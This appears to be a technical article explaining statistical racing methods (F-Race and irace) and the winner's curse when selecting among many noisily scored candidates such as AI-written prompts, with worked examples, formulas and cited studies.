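# Statistical racing and the winner's curse when selecting among AI-generated candidates

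## Choosing the best of many candidates from noisy scores

Racing is a family of statistical procedures for finding the best of many alternatives without testing them all equally. A racing procedure scores every alternative on a few test cases, drops those that do significantly worse than the leader, and uses the remaining tests on the rest. F-Race and irace, two well-known versions, began as ways to choose parameter settings for algorithms. The same problem now comes up wherever software produces alternatives faster than anyone can test them. For example, someone may have to choose among a hundred versions of a prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each task) that a language model wrote in minutes.

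*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a step common to prompt optimisers, self-modifying agents and program-search systems. The system modifies its current prompt or code, tests the new version on a limited number of tasks, and adopts it whenever it scores higher than the current version. It then usually logs the winning score as the measure of progress. But a score on a finite set of tasks is partly luck, and the highest-scoring version tends to have been lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true performance, an effect called the winner's curse.

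### True performance and measured score

Suppose an engineer needs a prompt that lets a language model tell whether a customer's message is a complaint. The engineer has another model write 100 prompts, draws messages from the company's archive, tries the prompts on them and marks each answer right or wrong. Each prompt is called a candidate, and each message is called an instance, or item.

The engineer wants to know a candidate's true performance, which is its expected score over the whole distribution of messages, including those customers have yet to write. If answers are marked right or wrong, this is the probability of a correct answer on a randomly drawn message. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The engineer cannot observe true performance, only the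 sample average, which is the share of correct answers on the messages drawn for the test.

The sample average of any one candidate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repeated draws of items. The standard error gives the typical size of those errors. For a candidate with true performance $p$ and a sample of $n$ independent items it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

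If a prompt is right 70% of the time and is tested on 50 messages, its measured score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/50}$, or about 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true 70%, or between 57% and 83%. Halving that range takes four times as many messages.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise into data noise, which arises because a different sample of questions would have been easier or harder, and prediction noise, which arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. The formula above covers both, provided that the model answers each question once.

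Choosing a prompt means comparing candidates, and for that it matters a good deal whether they face the same items. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, to borrow an illustration from Wang, the second may just have had easier questions. Had both sat the same exam, the ten points would mean more. A paired comparison takes the difference between two candidates' scores item by item and averages the differences. The variance of that average is

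$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two candidates' scores on an item. With separate items the covariance term vanishes. With shared items it is usually positive, since even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard, and Miller calls the reduction in variance "free" for that reason.

Testing prompts on the same items can make their comparison much more precise. An item that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them, and rewrites of one instruction agree on most items. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the variance of the difference was between about 0.03 and 0.2 per item. With 50 shared items, that gives a standard error of 2.4 to 6.3 points for the difference between two prompts. If two prompts with 70% accuracy were tested on separate sets of 50 items, the standard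 error of the difference would be 9.2 points. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Two models near 50% accuracy have to differ by about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

### Why the highest score is too high

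A measured score is the sum of a candidate's true performance and an error. Each candidate's error averages zero before anyone looks at the scores. But picking the highest score favours candidates with positive errors, because a high score can come from good performance, luck, or both, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, makes this exact. Let $v_i$ be the true performance of candidate $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its measured score. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest measured score and $b$ the candidate that is truly best. Then

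$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $w$, and the right one holds because $w$ scored at least as high as $b$. The error on the far right averages zero over repeated draws of the test items, because which candidate is $b$ does not depend on the scores. The overstatement on the far left therefore averages zero or more, and it averages exactly zero only if the top scorer is truly the best candidate with probability one.

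The highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated even if the scores are not normally distributed, the test has no flaws and there are only two candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves this for the special case of equally good candidates with independent scores. If a single score falls at or below some value with probability $F$, then all $N$ scores do so with probability $F^N$. With two or more candidates, $F^N$ is smaller than $F$ unless $F$ is 0 or 1, so the highest score is more likely than a single score to exceed that value.

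The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about it in 1971. Oil companies bid for drilling rights using uncertain estimates, and the company that most overestimates a tract's value tends to win it. Thaler suggests reproducing the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be below the coins' value and the winning bid above it.

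The effect doesn't require rival bidders. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) applies the idea to decision analysis, where one person estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. That person should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The engineer with 100 prompts is in this position. Later writers often use "winner's curse" for both the auction case and the case of a single decision-maker.

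### A hundred equally good prompts

The simplest case to calculate is one in which there is nothing to find. Suppose that all 100 prompts have a true performance of exactly 70%, and that the engineer tries each on its own random set of 50 messages, so that the errors are independent. Each score then scatters around 70% with a standard error of 6.5 points, in roughly the shape of a normal curve. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The best score therefore averages

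$$70 + 2.51\times 6.5 \approx 86\%.$$

The normal curve is slightly off here, because a score on 50 items moves in steps of two percentage points and cannot exceed 100%. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives the exact distribution of the top score. The chance that none of $m$ equally accurate classifiers gets more than $x$ items right is the chance that a single one doesn't, raised to the power $m$. With the numbers above, the exact average top score is 85.3%. Either way, the engineer reports an accuracy of about 86% for a prompt that is right 70% of the time for customers.

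Their title refers to a more extreme case. A program that guesses fair coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right. Among 1,000 such programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one does so, and that program's owner could believe that it predicts coin flips.

The size of the effect depends quite differently on the number of candidates and the number of items. The following table shows the average overstatement of the best score, in percentage points, when all candidates have 70% true performance, calculated with the normal approximation.

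| Candidates | 50 items each | 200 items each | 800 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the overstatement in the winner's score by a little over half. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before, but candidates are easy to generate, while halving the error requires four times as many test items.

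Equal candidates and independent errors both make the winner's curse larger than it would usually be. When the candidates differ in true value, the top scorer is often chosen because it is best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the figures in their original paper, give results for three options with evenly spaced true values and independent normal errors in their estimates. With no gap between neighbours, the chosen option's estimate overstates its true value by an average of 0.85 standard errors. With a gap of one standard error, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the average overstatement is still 0.54 standard errors. With a gap of three, the best option is chosen 98% of the time, and the overstatement falls to 0.07.

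Scoring every candidate on the same items also reduces the winner's curse. If all 100 prompts are scored on the same 50 messages and those messages happen to be easy, every score rises. This shared error doesn't affect which prompt wins and averages zero over repeated draws, so only the error specific to each prompt contributes to the overstatement. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with 90% true accuracy, on 3,000 items. With independent errors, the best score averaged 91.7%. With a correlation between classifiers of about 0.36, which they derived from the similarity of leading image-recognition models, it averaged 91.4%, so most of the bias remained.

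Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured a larger difference on real answers. They ran one small language model under eight combinations of prompting and sampling settings, stored its graded answers, and drew test sets from them 20,000 times. Each selection used 64 items in total. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the best score exceeded the true performance of the best configuration by 18.9 points when each configuration had eight items of its own, and by 3.1 points when all eight shared the 64 items. Sharing therefore reduced the excess by a factor of 6.1. Part of that reduction comes from the larger sample, since sharing gives each configuration eight times as many items, which would shrink the standard error by a factor of about 2.8 even without correlation.

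### Three errors that come apart

The engineer can discard the best prompt, choose a bad one, or believe a score that is too high. These errors are easy to confuse, but a method that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another.

A false elimination occurs when the engineer drops a candidate that is truly at least as good as every other. The usual measure of how poor a choice is is called regret, which is the true performance of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Inflation measures how much the winner's score overstates its performance. It is the winner's score on the data used to choose it minus its true performance. Because true performance can't be observed directly, engineers in practice estimate inflation with held-out items, which played no part in generating or choosing the candidates.

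Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the last two quantities in a study of randomised experiments with several treatments. In the notation used above,

$$\underbrace{\hat v_w - v_w}_{\text{inflation}} \;=\; (\hat v_w - v_b) \;+\; \underbrace{(v_b - v_w)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The middle term is the winner's score minus the true performance of the best candidate, and some papers report it as the bias. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, this term was 3.1 points with shared items and 18.9 with separate ones. Regret was 0.4 and 2.5 points respectively, so inflation, defined as the winner's score minus its own true performance, was about 3.5 and 21.4 points.

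The 100 prompts are equally good, so regret is zero whichever one the engineer picks, even though keeping one means falsely eliminating 99 others that are tied for best. The reported score is still 16 points too high. If the engineer had picked a prompt at random and reported its score, the choice would have been just as good and the expected inflation would have been zero.

Choosing a worse candidate and overestimating the winner are distinct errors in less artificial cases too. Møllersen and Holsbø add a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% to their 1,000 independent classifiers with 90% true accuracy. On 3,000 items, the newcomer has only a 10% chance of matching the average best score of the other 1,000. Selecting by raw score will therefore usually reject the best candidate and lose about one point of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Viakhirev and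 colleagues found regret of about half a point whether candidates were tested on shared or separate items. But the best score exceeded the best true performance by 1.1 points with shared items and 6.9 with separate ones.

This is possible because the choice depends only on differences between scores, while inflation is an error in their level. In the running example, subtracting 16 points from all 100 scores would remove the average inflation and leave the same prompt in first place. Racing uses differences too. It collects more items and drops candidates that trail the leader by more than chance would explain.

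## How F-Race and irace eliminate candidates

Racing comes from machine learning. Maron and Moore (1994), in *Hoeffding Races*, used it to choose among predictive models without running every model on every test point. Their procedure puts an interval around each model's average error and drops a model once its whole interval lies above the leader's. The interval's width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded scores is likely to be from its expected value. The intervals are wide because the inequality has to hold whatever the scores' distribution. On 50 right-or-wrong items, the 95% interval reaches 19 percentage points either side of the average, compared with about 13 for the normal approximation at 70% accuracy.

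Hoeffding races also don't use the fact that the models face the same test points. Birattari, Stützle and colleagues introduced F-Race in *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (2002). It compares candidates item by item and still assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. They wanted to tune metaheuristics, which are general search methods with settings the user must choose.

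### The problem F-Race addresses

Their example is a pizza courier who gets a new batch of orders every half hour and runs a program to find a short route through the customers. The program has adjustable settings, and the courier wants the combination that will give the shortest routes on average over all future batches. Each batch is an instance, and each combination of settings is a candidate.

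Formally, there is a finite set $\Theta$ of candidates and a possibly infinite set $I$ of instances, which arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution $P_I$. Running candidate $\theta$ on instance $i$ for an allotted time gives a cost $c(\theta,i)$, such as the length of the tour. The cost is itself random, with distribution $P_C$, because the program makes random choices. The goal is the candidate with the lowest expected cost:

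$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta} C(\theta),\qquad C(\theta)=\int_I\int_C c(\theta,i)\,dP_C(c\mid\theta,i)\,dP_I(i).$$

If cost is the negative of the score, $C(\theta)$ is the negative of true performance. The outer integral averages over what Wang called data noise, and the inner one over prediction noise. F-Race works from a sample of instances.

The formulation assumes that the tuning instances come from the same distribution as those the winner will later be used on. Birattari and colleagues also assume that more instances can be obtained with negligible effort. This is true of randomly generated delivery problems but less so of the engineer's complaint messages, because someone has to label each one before it can serve as a test.

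If an engineer runs every candidate on the same large set of instances and keeps the one with the best average, they have to fix the size of that set in advance, with little information to guide the choice, and run the worst prompt as many times as the best.

### One step of the race

F-Race keeps a shrinking set of survivors, $\Theta_0\supseteq\Theta_1\supseteq\Theta_2\supseteq\dots$, starting with all the candidates. At step $k$ it draws a new instance, runs every survivor on it once and records the results. Every survivor then has results on the same $k$ instances, and F-Race tests whether any have performed badly enough to be eliminated. The race ends when one candidate remains or the computing budget runs out.

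The test uses ranks instead of raw costs. On each instance, the survivor with the lowest cost gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Tied candidates share the average of the ranks they occupy. Like a paired comparison, this removes the effect of differences between instances, such as the number of cities on a tour. Ranking also avoids assuming that costs are normally distributed. This matters because Birattari and colleagues wanted to eliminate candidates after a handful of instances, when there are too few results for averages to be reliably close to normal.

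Suppose $m$ candidates are still in the race after $k$ instances. Let $R_{lj}$ be the rank of candidate $j$ on instance $l$, and $R_j$ the sum of its ranks. The Friedman statistic is

$$T=\frac{(m-1)\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R_j-\frac{k(m+1)}{2}\right)^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_{lj}^2-\frac{km(m+1)^2}{4}}.$$

The term $k(m+1)/2$ is the average rank sum. If every ordering of the candidates were equally likely on each instance, the rank sums would stay fairly close to this average, and $T$ would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. A value of $T$ above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of this distribution is evidence that at least one candidate tends to do better than at least one other. With $\alpha=0.05$, $T$ exceeds the quantile about 5% of the time when there is no difference between the candidates.

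If $T$ stays below the threshold, everyone goes through to the next instance. If it exceeds the threshold, F-Race compares each candidate with the best one, $h$, and drops candidate $j$ when

$$\frac{|R_j-R_h|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{2k\left(1-\dfrac{T}{k(m-1)}\right)\left(\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_{lj}^2-\dfrac{km(m+1)^2}{4}\right)}{(k-1)(m-1)}}}>t_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $t_{1-\alpha/2}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution, here with $(k-1)(m-1)$ degrees of freedom.

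### A worked example

Three candidates have run on five items, with these ranks:

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The average rank sum is $5\times 4/2=10$, so the squared deviations are 16, 0 and 16. The squared ranks add up to 14 on each item and 70 in all, and the term subtracted from them is $5\times3\times16/4=60$. The statistic is therefore

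$$T=\frac{2\times(16+0+16)}{70-60}=6.4.$$

The 95% threshold for two degrees of freedom is 5.99, so the test rejects, and F-Race moves on to the comparisons with A, the leader. Their common denominator is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times5\times(1-6.4/10)\times10}{4\times2}}=\sqrt{4.5}\approx2.12.$$

B's rank sum is 4 above A's, which gives a ratio of 1.89. C's is 8 above, which gives 3.77. The threshold with eight degrees of freedom is 2.31, so F-Race drops C and keeps B.

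B survives even though A beat it on four of the five items. F-Race now draws a sixth item and ranks only A and B on all six. With two candidates and no ties, the Friedman statistic reduces to the squared difference between A's wins and losses, divided by the number of items. On the first five items that is $3^2/5=1.8$, well below the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. If A wins the next three items, the statistic reaches $6^2/8=4.5$ and F-Race eliminates B.

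The quantity $T/(k(m-1))$ in the second formula is Kendall's coefficient of concordance. It is 1 when the candidates rank in the same order on every item, and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Here it is 0.64. The denominator shrinks as concordance rises, so when the rankings are very similar across items, a candidate can be eliminated for trailing by very little.

Right-or-wrong scoring produces many ties, and an item on which all the candidates tie adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator of the Friedman statistic. If all the engineer's prompts tie on each of five messages, those messages give the test no basis for eliminating any prompt.

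### From one race to many

F-Race needs a finite list of candidates. Birattari and colleagues made one by allowing four values for each of four settings of an ant-colony algorithm, which gave 256 combinations. With eleven settings, the same approach would give over four million. Iterated F-Race instead races a small sample of candidates, generates new ones that resemble the survivors, and races again.

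The R package irace implements this method and several extensions. It dates to 2012, according to R Observatory's *Iterated Racing for Automatic Algorithm Configuration*. *The irace Package* (Lopez-Ibanez, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues, 2016) presents the main extensions, including restarts when the search converges too early and a rule that protects the best candidates from earlier rounds.

The user guide for irace 4.2.0, from February 2025, describes a run with a budget of 1,000 evaluations, where an evaluation is one candidate on one instance. The program being tuned searches for short tours and has eleven settings. For eleven settings, irace plans at least $\lfloor 2+\log_2 11\rfloor=5$ rounds, and it allots 200 evaluations to the first. That round starts with 33 candidates, so that each could run on at least six instances. One is the program's default configuration, supplied by the user.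 The rest come from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over the range of possible settings.

By default, irace eliminates no candidates until all of them have run on five instances, then tests after each new instance. In the example, the first test reduces the number of candidates from 33 to 3.

Five instances were enough to eliminate so many candidates because the instances agreed closely. Concordance after four of them was 0.98. If it was still about that high after the fifth, the formula above gives a critical gap in rank sums of just under 10, so a candidate would have been eliminated if it finished, on average, about two places behind the leader in a field of 33. Among the three that remained, concordance was only 0.16, which corresponds to a Friedman statistic of 1.6, below the threshold of 5.99. The test had quickly separated good settings from bad ones but provided almost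 no evidence about which of the good ones was best.

A race in irace also stops once the number of survivors falls to a minimum, here five. The first race therefore ended after 165 evaluations, and its three survivors became elites. To produce a new candidate, irace picks an elite as the parent and samples settings from a distribution based on the parent's settings. If the new candidates are nearly identical to their parents, a "soft restart" partly resets the distribution so that the search doesn't narrow too soon. The new candidates then race against the elites.

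The log from this run lists eight successive sets of elites. Candidate 31 led the first two and candidate 75 led the third. Candidate 113, a descendant of 75, led the fourth, fell behind 118 and later 149, and led again at the end, when it had results on 16 instances. Even late in a run, the lead can pass between candidates that the test can't distinguish.

### Protecting the elites

If each round started afresh with new instances, a candidate that had done well on twenty instances could do badly on the next five and be eliminated in favor of newcomers with no earlier results. Lopez-Ibanez and colleagues introduced elitist racing so that the best candidates returned would also be those with results on the most instances. It is now the default.

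Under the elitist rule, irace can't discard an elite until the newcomers still in the race have run on every instance that the elite has. For example, if three elites have results on five instances and thirty newcomers join them, the new race begins with one fresh instance, on which all 33 candidates run. It then returns to the five old instances, where only the newcomers need to run because irace has stored the elites' results. Newcomers can be eliminated starting with the fifth instance of the race, but elites can't be eliminated until the sixth, when all the remaining candidates have results on the same instances. If a test rejects an elite before then, irace keeps the elite and prints an exclamation mark in the log.

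Reusing earlier results saves three evaluations on each old instance in this example and, more importantly, lets evidence about the elites build up across rounds. It assumes that a candidate would get the same result now as it did in an earlier round, which is reasonable for a program run on a fixed file but not for every system people now want to tune.

Once the old instances are used up, the race continues on new ones. It stops if two tests fail to eliminate a candidate, if too few candidates are left, or if the round's budget runs out. The limit of two keeps irace from using its budget to separate near-equal candidates when it could be trying new candidates. The candidates left when the race stops haven't been shown to be equally good, since it may have ended before the tests could detect a difference.

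### Choosing the test

The Friedman test is the default in irace, and the main alternative is a $t$-test on mean costs. The two can give different results. If, in the worked example, A costs 10 units more than B on item 4 and 1 unit less on each of the other four items, the ranks are the same as before and A still leads, but its average cost is 1.2 units higher than B's. F-Race is meant to minimise expected cost, and by that criterion the ranking puts the wrong candidate first.

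The irace developers recommend the Friedman test when the winner should be among the best on as many instances as possible, or when the scale of costs varies greatly between instances. They recommend the $t$-test when the goal is a low average cost, particularly when minimizing running time. The $t$-test is the default when irace uses adaptive capping, which cuts off slow runs early.

Ranks and averages don't conflict for the engineer's prompts, because each answer is either right or wrong. On any item, a wrong answer always ranks $m/2$ places below a right one, however many of the $m$ prompts got the item right. The prompt with the lowest rank sum is therefore the one with the most correct answers. The conflict comes back if answers are scored on a graded scale, such as 1 to 10.

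The $t$-test can also be used with the Bonferroni or Holm correction, both of which require stronger evidence when a test involves many comparisons. The developers advise against both because the test usually becomes so strict that the search stagnates. They acknowledge that a less strict test drops candidates on less evidence and is more likely to drop good ones.

By default, irace runs its first test after five instances. If some candidates do well on one type of instance and badly on another, the first five may be misleading, so the developers suggest waiting for ten. A user can also group the instances into blocks with one of each type, and irace then eliminates candidates only after complete blocks. If the engineer's customers write in three languages, a block would hold three messages, and the first test would come after five blocks, or 15 messages.

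The guide gives the opposite advice for tuning a machine-learning model by cross-validation. The data is split into ten parts, and each part counts as an instance, used to test a model trained on the other nine. The guide recommends a $t$-test after only two instances, to discard candidates aggressively. A paired $t$-test on two instances has one degree of freedom, so the mean difference must be 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The test can therefore eliminate a candidate this early only if the two differences are nearly identical.

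By default, irace assumes that the program being tuned is randomized. It pairs each instance with a random seed and runs every candidate on that instance with the same seed, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. If it runs out of instances, it reuses them with new seeds. If the user declares the program deterministic, each instance appears at most once in a race, and irace performs no statistical test when there are fewer than five instances.

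These are the defaults that matter most for elimination:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Instances before the first test | 5 |
| Instances between later tests | 1 |
| Test | Friedman, or $t$-test with adaptive capping |
| Confidence level | 0.95 |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | none |
| Survivors at which a race stops | $\lfloor 2+\log_2(\text{number of settings})\rfloor$ |
| Elitist rule | on |
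| New instances at the start of an elitist race | 1 |
| Tests without an elimination before a race stops | 2 |
| Post-selection race | on |

These values come from the 4.2.0 guide, and the manual page for irace's *defaultScenario*, built in February 2026, lists the same ones. The release notes for irace (2026), which run to version 4.4.3 of April 2026, record no later change to them. Version 4.5 followed in September, and the changes R Observatory lists for it don't affect elimination.

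The F-Race procedure described above differs from irace in one detail. When only two candidates remain under the Friedman option, irace decides which is better using an estimate from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for both the size and the direction of the differences.

### After the last race

When the search ends, irace may have some budget left, but not enough for another round. Since version 4.0, released in November 2024, it has automatically spent the remainder on a post-selection race, which creates no new candidates. irace first tries to run the best candidates on instances they haven't been run on. If the budget is too small for that, it runs candidates that have fewer results than the leader. The race isn't automatic when the user sets the budget as running time, and since version 4.4.3 it has required the elitist rule to be on.

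Despite its name, the post-selection race is part of selection, not an independent check on the winner. Its results can change which candidate comes first, so the instances it uses belong to the selection set, along with those from the earlier races.

The independent check is a separate option that irace calls testing. The user supplies a second set of instances, and by default irace runs only the final winner on them after the search. It can also test several of the final elites, or the elites from every round, which shows whether progress during the search carried over to new instances. Each candidate runs once per test instance because the developers reason that a fixed number of runs is always better used on different instances than on repeats of the same ones.

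The winner's average performance on new test instances is an unbiased estimate of its true performance. But irace doesn't set any instances aside for testing. Unless the user provides a test set, irace reports only the winner's average performance on the instances used to choose it.

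## What the elimination tests do and do not guarantee

F-Race tests at the 5% level, and irace's default confidence level is 0.95. It would be natural to conclude that the best candidate has a 95% chance of surviving the race, and that any survivor is as good a choice as any other. For that to follow, five things would have to be true:

1. The test rejects by mistake 5% of the time.
2. The test compares only two candidates.
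3. The race runs the test only once.
4. The candidate with the best ranks also has the highest true performance.
5. Candidates that the test can't separate are equally good.

None of these holds in general for F-Race or irace. Some of the failures do little harm in practice, but one can make a race discard the better candidate almost every time.

### What the 5% refers to

Birattari and colleagues call the Friedman test's level approximate because it relies on the chi-squared approximation. With two candidates, five items and no ties, the statistic passes the threshold only if one candidate wins all five. When the two are evenly matched, that happens 6.25% of the time (2 in 32). With three candidates on five items, the true level is 3.9%.

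These discrepancies are small. A larger problem is that under the null hypothesis, which makes every ranking equally likely, the candidates don't differ, so there is no single best one to eliminate by mistake. A real batch of prompts usually contains some bad ones. Once there is enough evidence against them, the overall test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, and F-Race then compares every candidate with the leader at the 5% level. From then on, the overall test no longer limits the risk of eliminating a good candidate because of chance differences among the good ones.

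### Comparing every candidate with a lucky leader

Suppose 99 of the engineer's 100 prompts are equally good and one is hopeless, so the overall test soon rejects. Suppose also that each good prompt's score has an independent, roughly normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 99 scores is on average about $2.5\sigma$ above the true value. The difference between two scores has a standard error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the pairwise test drops any prompt that trails the leader by more than $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.77\sigma$. It therefore drops good prompts whose error is below about $-0.27\sigma$, which is about 40% of them.

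If the engineer had chosen two of these prompts in advance and compared only them, the test would have dropped one 5% of the time. The rate is much higher in the race because the leader is whichever prompt scored best, and the winner's curse inflates its lead over all the others. A Bonferroni correction for 99 comparisons would reduce the share of good prompts dropped from 40% to about 1%.

Eliminating 40% of a group of equally good prompts does no harm, since those that remain are just as good. Eliminating a prompt that is slightly better than the rest does. If the difference between two prompts has a variance of 0.1 per item, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured, $\sigma$ is about 3.2 percentage points after 50 shared items. A prompt that is truly 3.2 points better than the rest then has about a 12% chance of being eliminated in a single round of comparisons. If it is 10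 points better, the chance is well under 1%.

### Testing again after every item

A race also repeats its test as results come in, and repeated testing at a fixed significance level raises the false-positive rate. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because doctors want to stop a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). With normally distributed data and no true difference, a researcher who tests at the 5% level after each new batch, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-positive rate of about 14% over five tests, 19% over ten and 25% over twenty.

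Ten tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time if each used fresh data. The actual rate is lower because each test reuses all the earlier results. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation of 10,000 trials of a treatment with no effect, with a test after every 30 patients, ten in all. In 19% of the trials, the result was significant at some point. Testing at the 1.06% level each time brought the overall rate back to 5%. For five tests the corrected level is 1.58%. McPherson had published almost the same threshold for ten tests, 1.07%, in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

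Under the same normal approximation, the tests after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 instances on irace's default schedule would alone have a 14% chance of separating two equally good candidates by luck, and the tests in between can only raise that chance. A dropped candidate can't return to the race, however well it would have done on later instances, so one unlucky stretch is enough to eliminate a newcomer in irace for the rest of the race.

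### When ranks and averages disagree

More data reduces most of the errors described so far, but it makes the error that comes from ranking worse. Suppose a grader scores answers on a scale, and prompt A beats prompt B by 1 point on 60% of items but loses to it by 5 points on the other 40%. A wins more often, so it ranks first. But the average difference is

$$0.6\times1-0.4\times5=-1.4,$$

which means that A's true performance is 1.4 points lower. If A wins exactly 60% of $n$ items, the Friedman statistic for the two prompts is $(0.2n)^2/n=0.04n$, which passes the threshold of 3.84 at 96 items. F-Race then eliminates B, the better prompt, and the probability of this mistake approaches 100% as the number of items grows. A paired $t$-test would typically find B significantly better after about 20 items.

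For graded scores and costs, switching to the $t$-test doesn't always solve this problem, because averages of a few results can mislead when the results are far from normally distributed. In *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran more than 200 settings of a randomised search algorithm 200 times on each of 24 mathematical functions. They treated each setting's average over the 200 runs on a function as its true performance, then drew samples of 15 runs to see how often a test picked the wrong setting.

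On one function, both the $t$-test and a rank test were wrong more than 5% of the time, even for some pairs whose true averages differed by as much as 60%. The $t$-test made fewer mistakes but was inconclusive more often. On another function, every setting had occasional disastrous runs, and a setting could look good because its sample included none of them.

They also simulated 1,000 races per function among 33 good settings. Neither test did best on every function, and some races finished with a setting more than 20% worse than the best one that had entered. The Friedman test did relatively badly on some of the functions where irace had lost most. The $t$-test did well partly because it used many more runs, as it often failed to eliminate enough settings before the limit of 10,000 runs. Racing was still much more reliable than picking the setting with the best average after a few runs of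 each. Each function was fixed, so all the noise came from the algorithm's own random choices. Racing on varied instances can also gain from pairing, so losses there may be smaller.

### What survival means

In the lecture slides *Race*, Chiarandini calculates how many wins it takes to show that one algorithm is better than another. An algorithm would win at least 7 of 10 instances 17.2% of the time against an equally good one. For 95% confidence, it has to win at least 9 of 10, or 15 of 20.

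Now suppose one prompt really beats another on 70% of the items where they differ. It has a 15% chance of winning at least 9 of the first 10 such items and a 42% chance of winning at least 15 of the first 20. The clearly worse prompt therefore survives the test 85% of the time after 10 items and 58% of the time after 20.

The irace user guide describes elites as candidates that showed no statistically significant difference during the race. irace lists them from best to worst, and a user who needs only one takes the top of the list, but no test supports that choice. Even if the race always kept the best candidate, the user could still pick a different survivor.

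Being the only survivor of a test does not prove that a candidate is the best. In a log from irace version 4.1, the first test eliminated all but one of 33 candidates after five instances. The remaining candidate dropped out of the elites two rounds later.

### The 2002 experiment

If the nominal 5% means so little, F-Race has to be judged by how good its choices are. Birattari and colleagues tested this when they introduced it. They ran each of 256 configurations of an ant-colony algorithm once, for ten seconds, on each of 400 randomly generated travelling-salesman problems with 300 to 500 cities. This took about 12 days of computing. They stored the 102,400 results in a table so that they could simulate a race by looking results up instead of running the algorithm again.

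The experiment simulated 1,000 races, shuffling the order of the problems each time. Each race had a budget of $5\times256=1{,}280$ runs, about three and a half hours of computing, which was enough to test all 256 configurations on only five problems. When the budget ran out, the best surviving configuration was tested on ten problems not used in the selection.

One study compared F-Race with two races based on paired $t$-tests, one with no correction for multiple comparisons and one with the Bonferroni correction. All three used the same problems in the same order.

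| Procedure | Average survivors when the budget ran out | Average instances each survivor had seen |
|---|---|---|
| F-Race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
| Uncorrected $t$-tests | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Bonferroni-corrected $t$-tests | 253.8 | 5 |

The Bonferroni race dropped only about two of the 256 configurations, so it was nearly the same as testing them all equally. A strict test is especially wasteful early in a race. With five instances, an uncorrected paired $t$-test requires a mean difference of 2.8 standard errors. Correcting for 255 comparisons with the leader raises that threshold to about 13 standard errors. Almost no candidate trails the leader by that much, so the race keeps evaluating bad candidates and never collects enough data to drop them.

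On the held-out problems, F-Race's choices were significantly better at the 5% level than those of either $t$-test race. Birattari and colleagues also compared F-Race with a method they called Cheat, which ran all 256 configurations on as many problems as F-Race had used. Cheat needed about 19,950 runs per trial, equivalent to about 55 hours, and its choices did not differ significantly from F-Race's.

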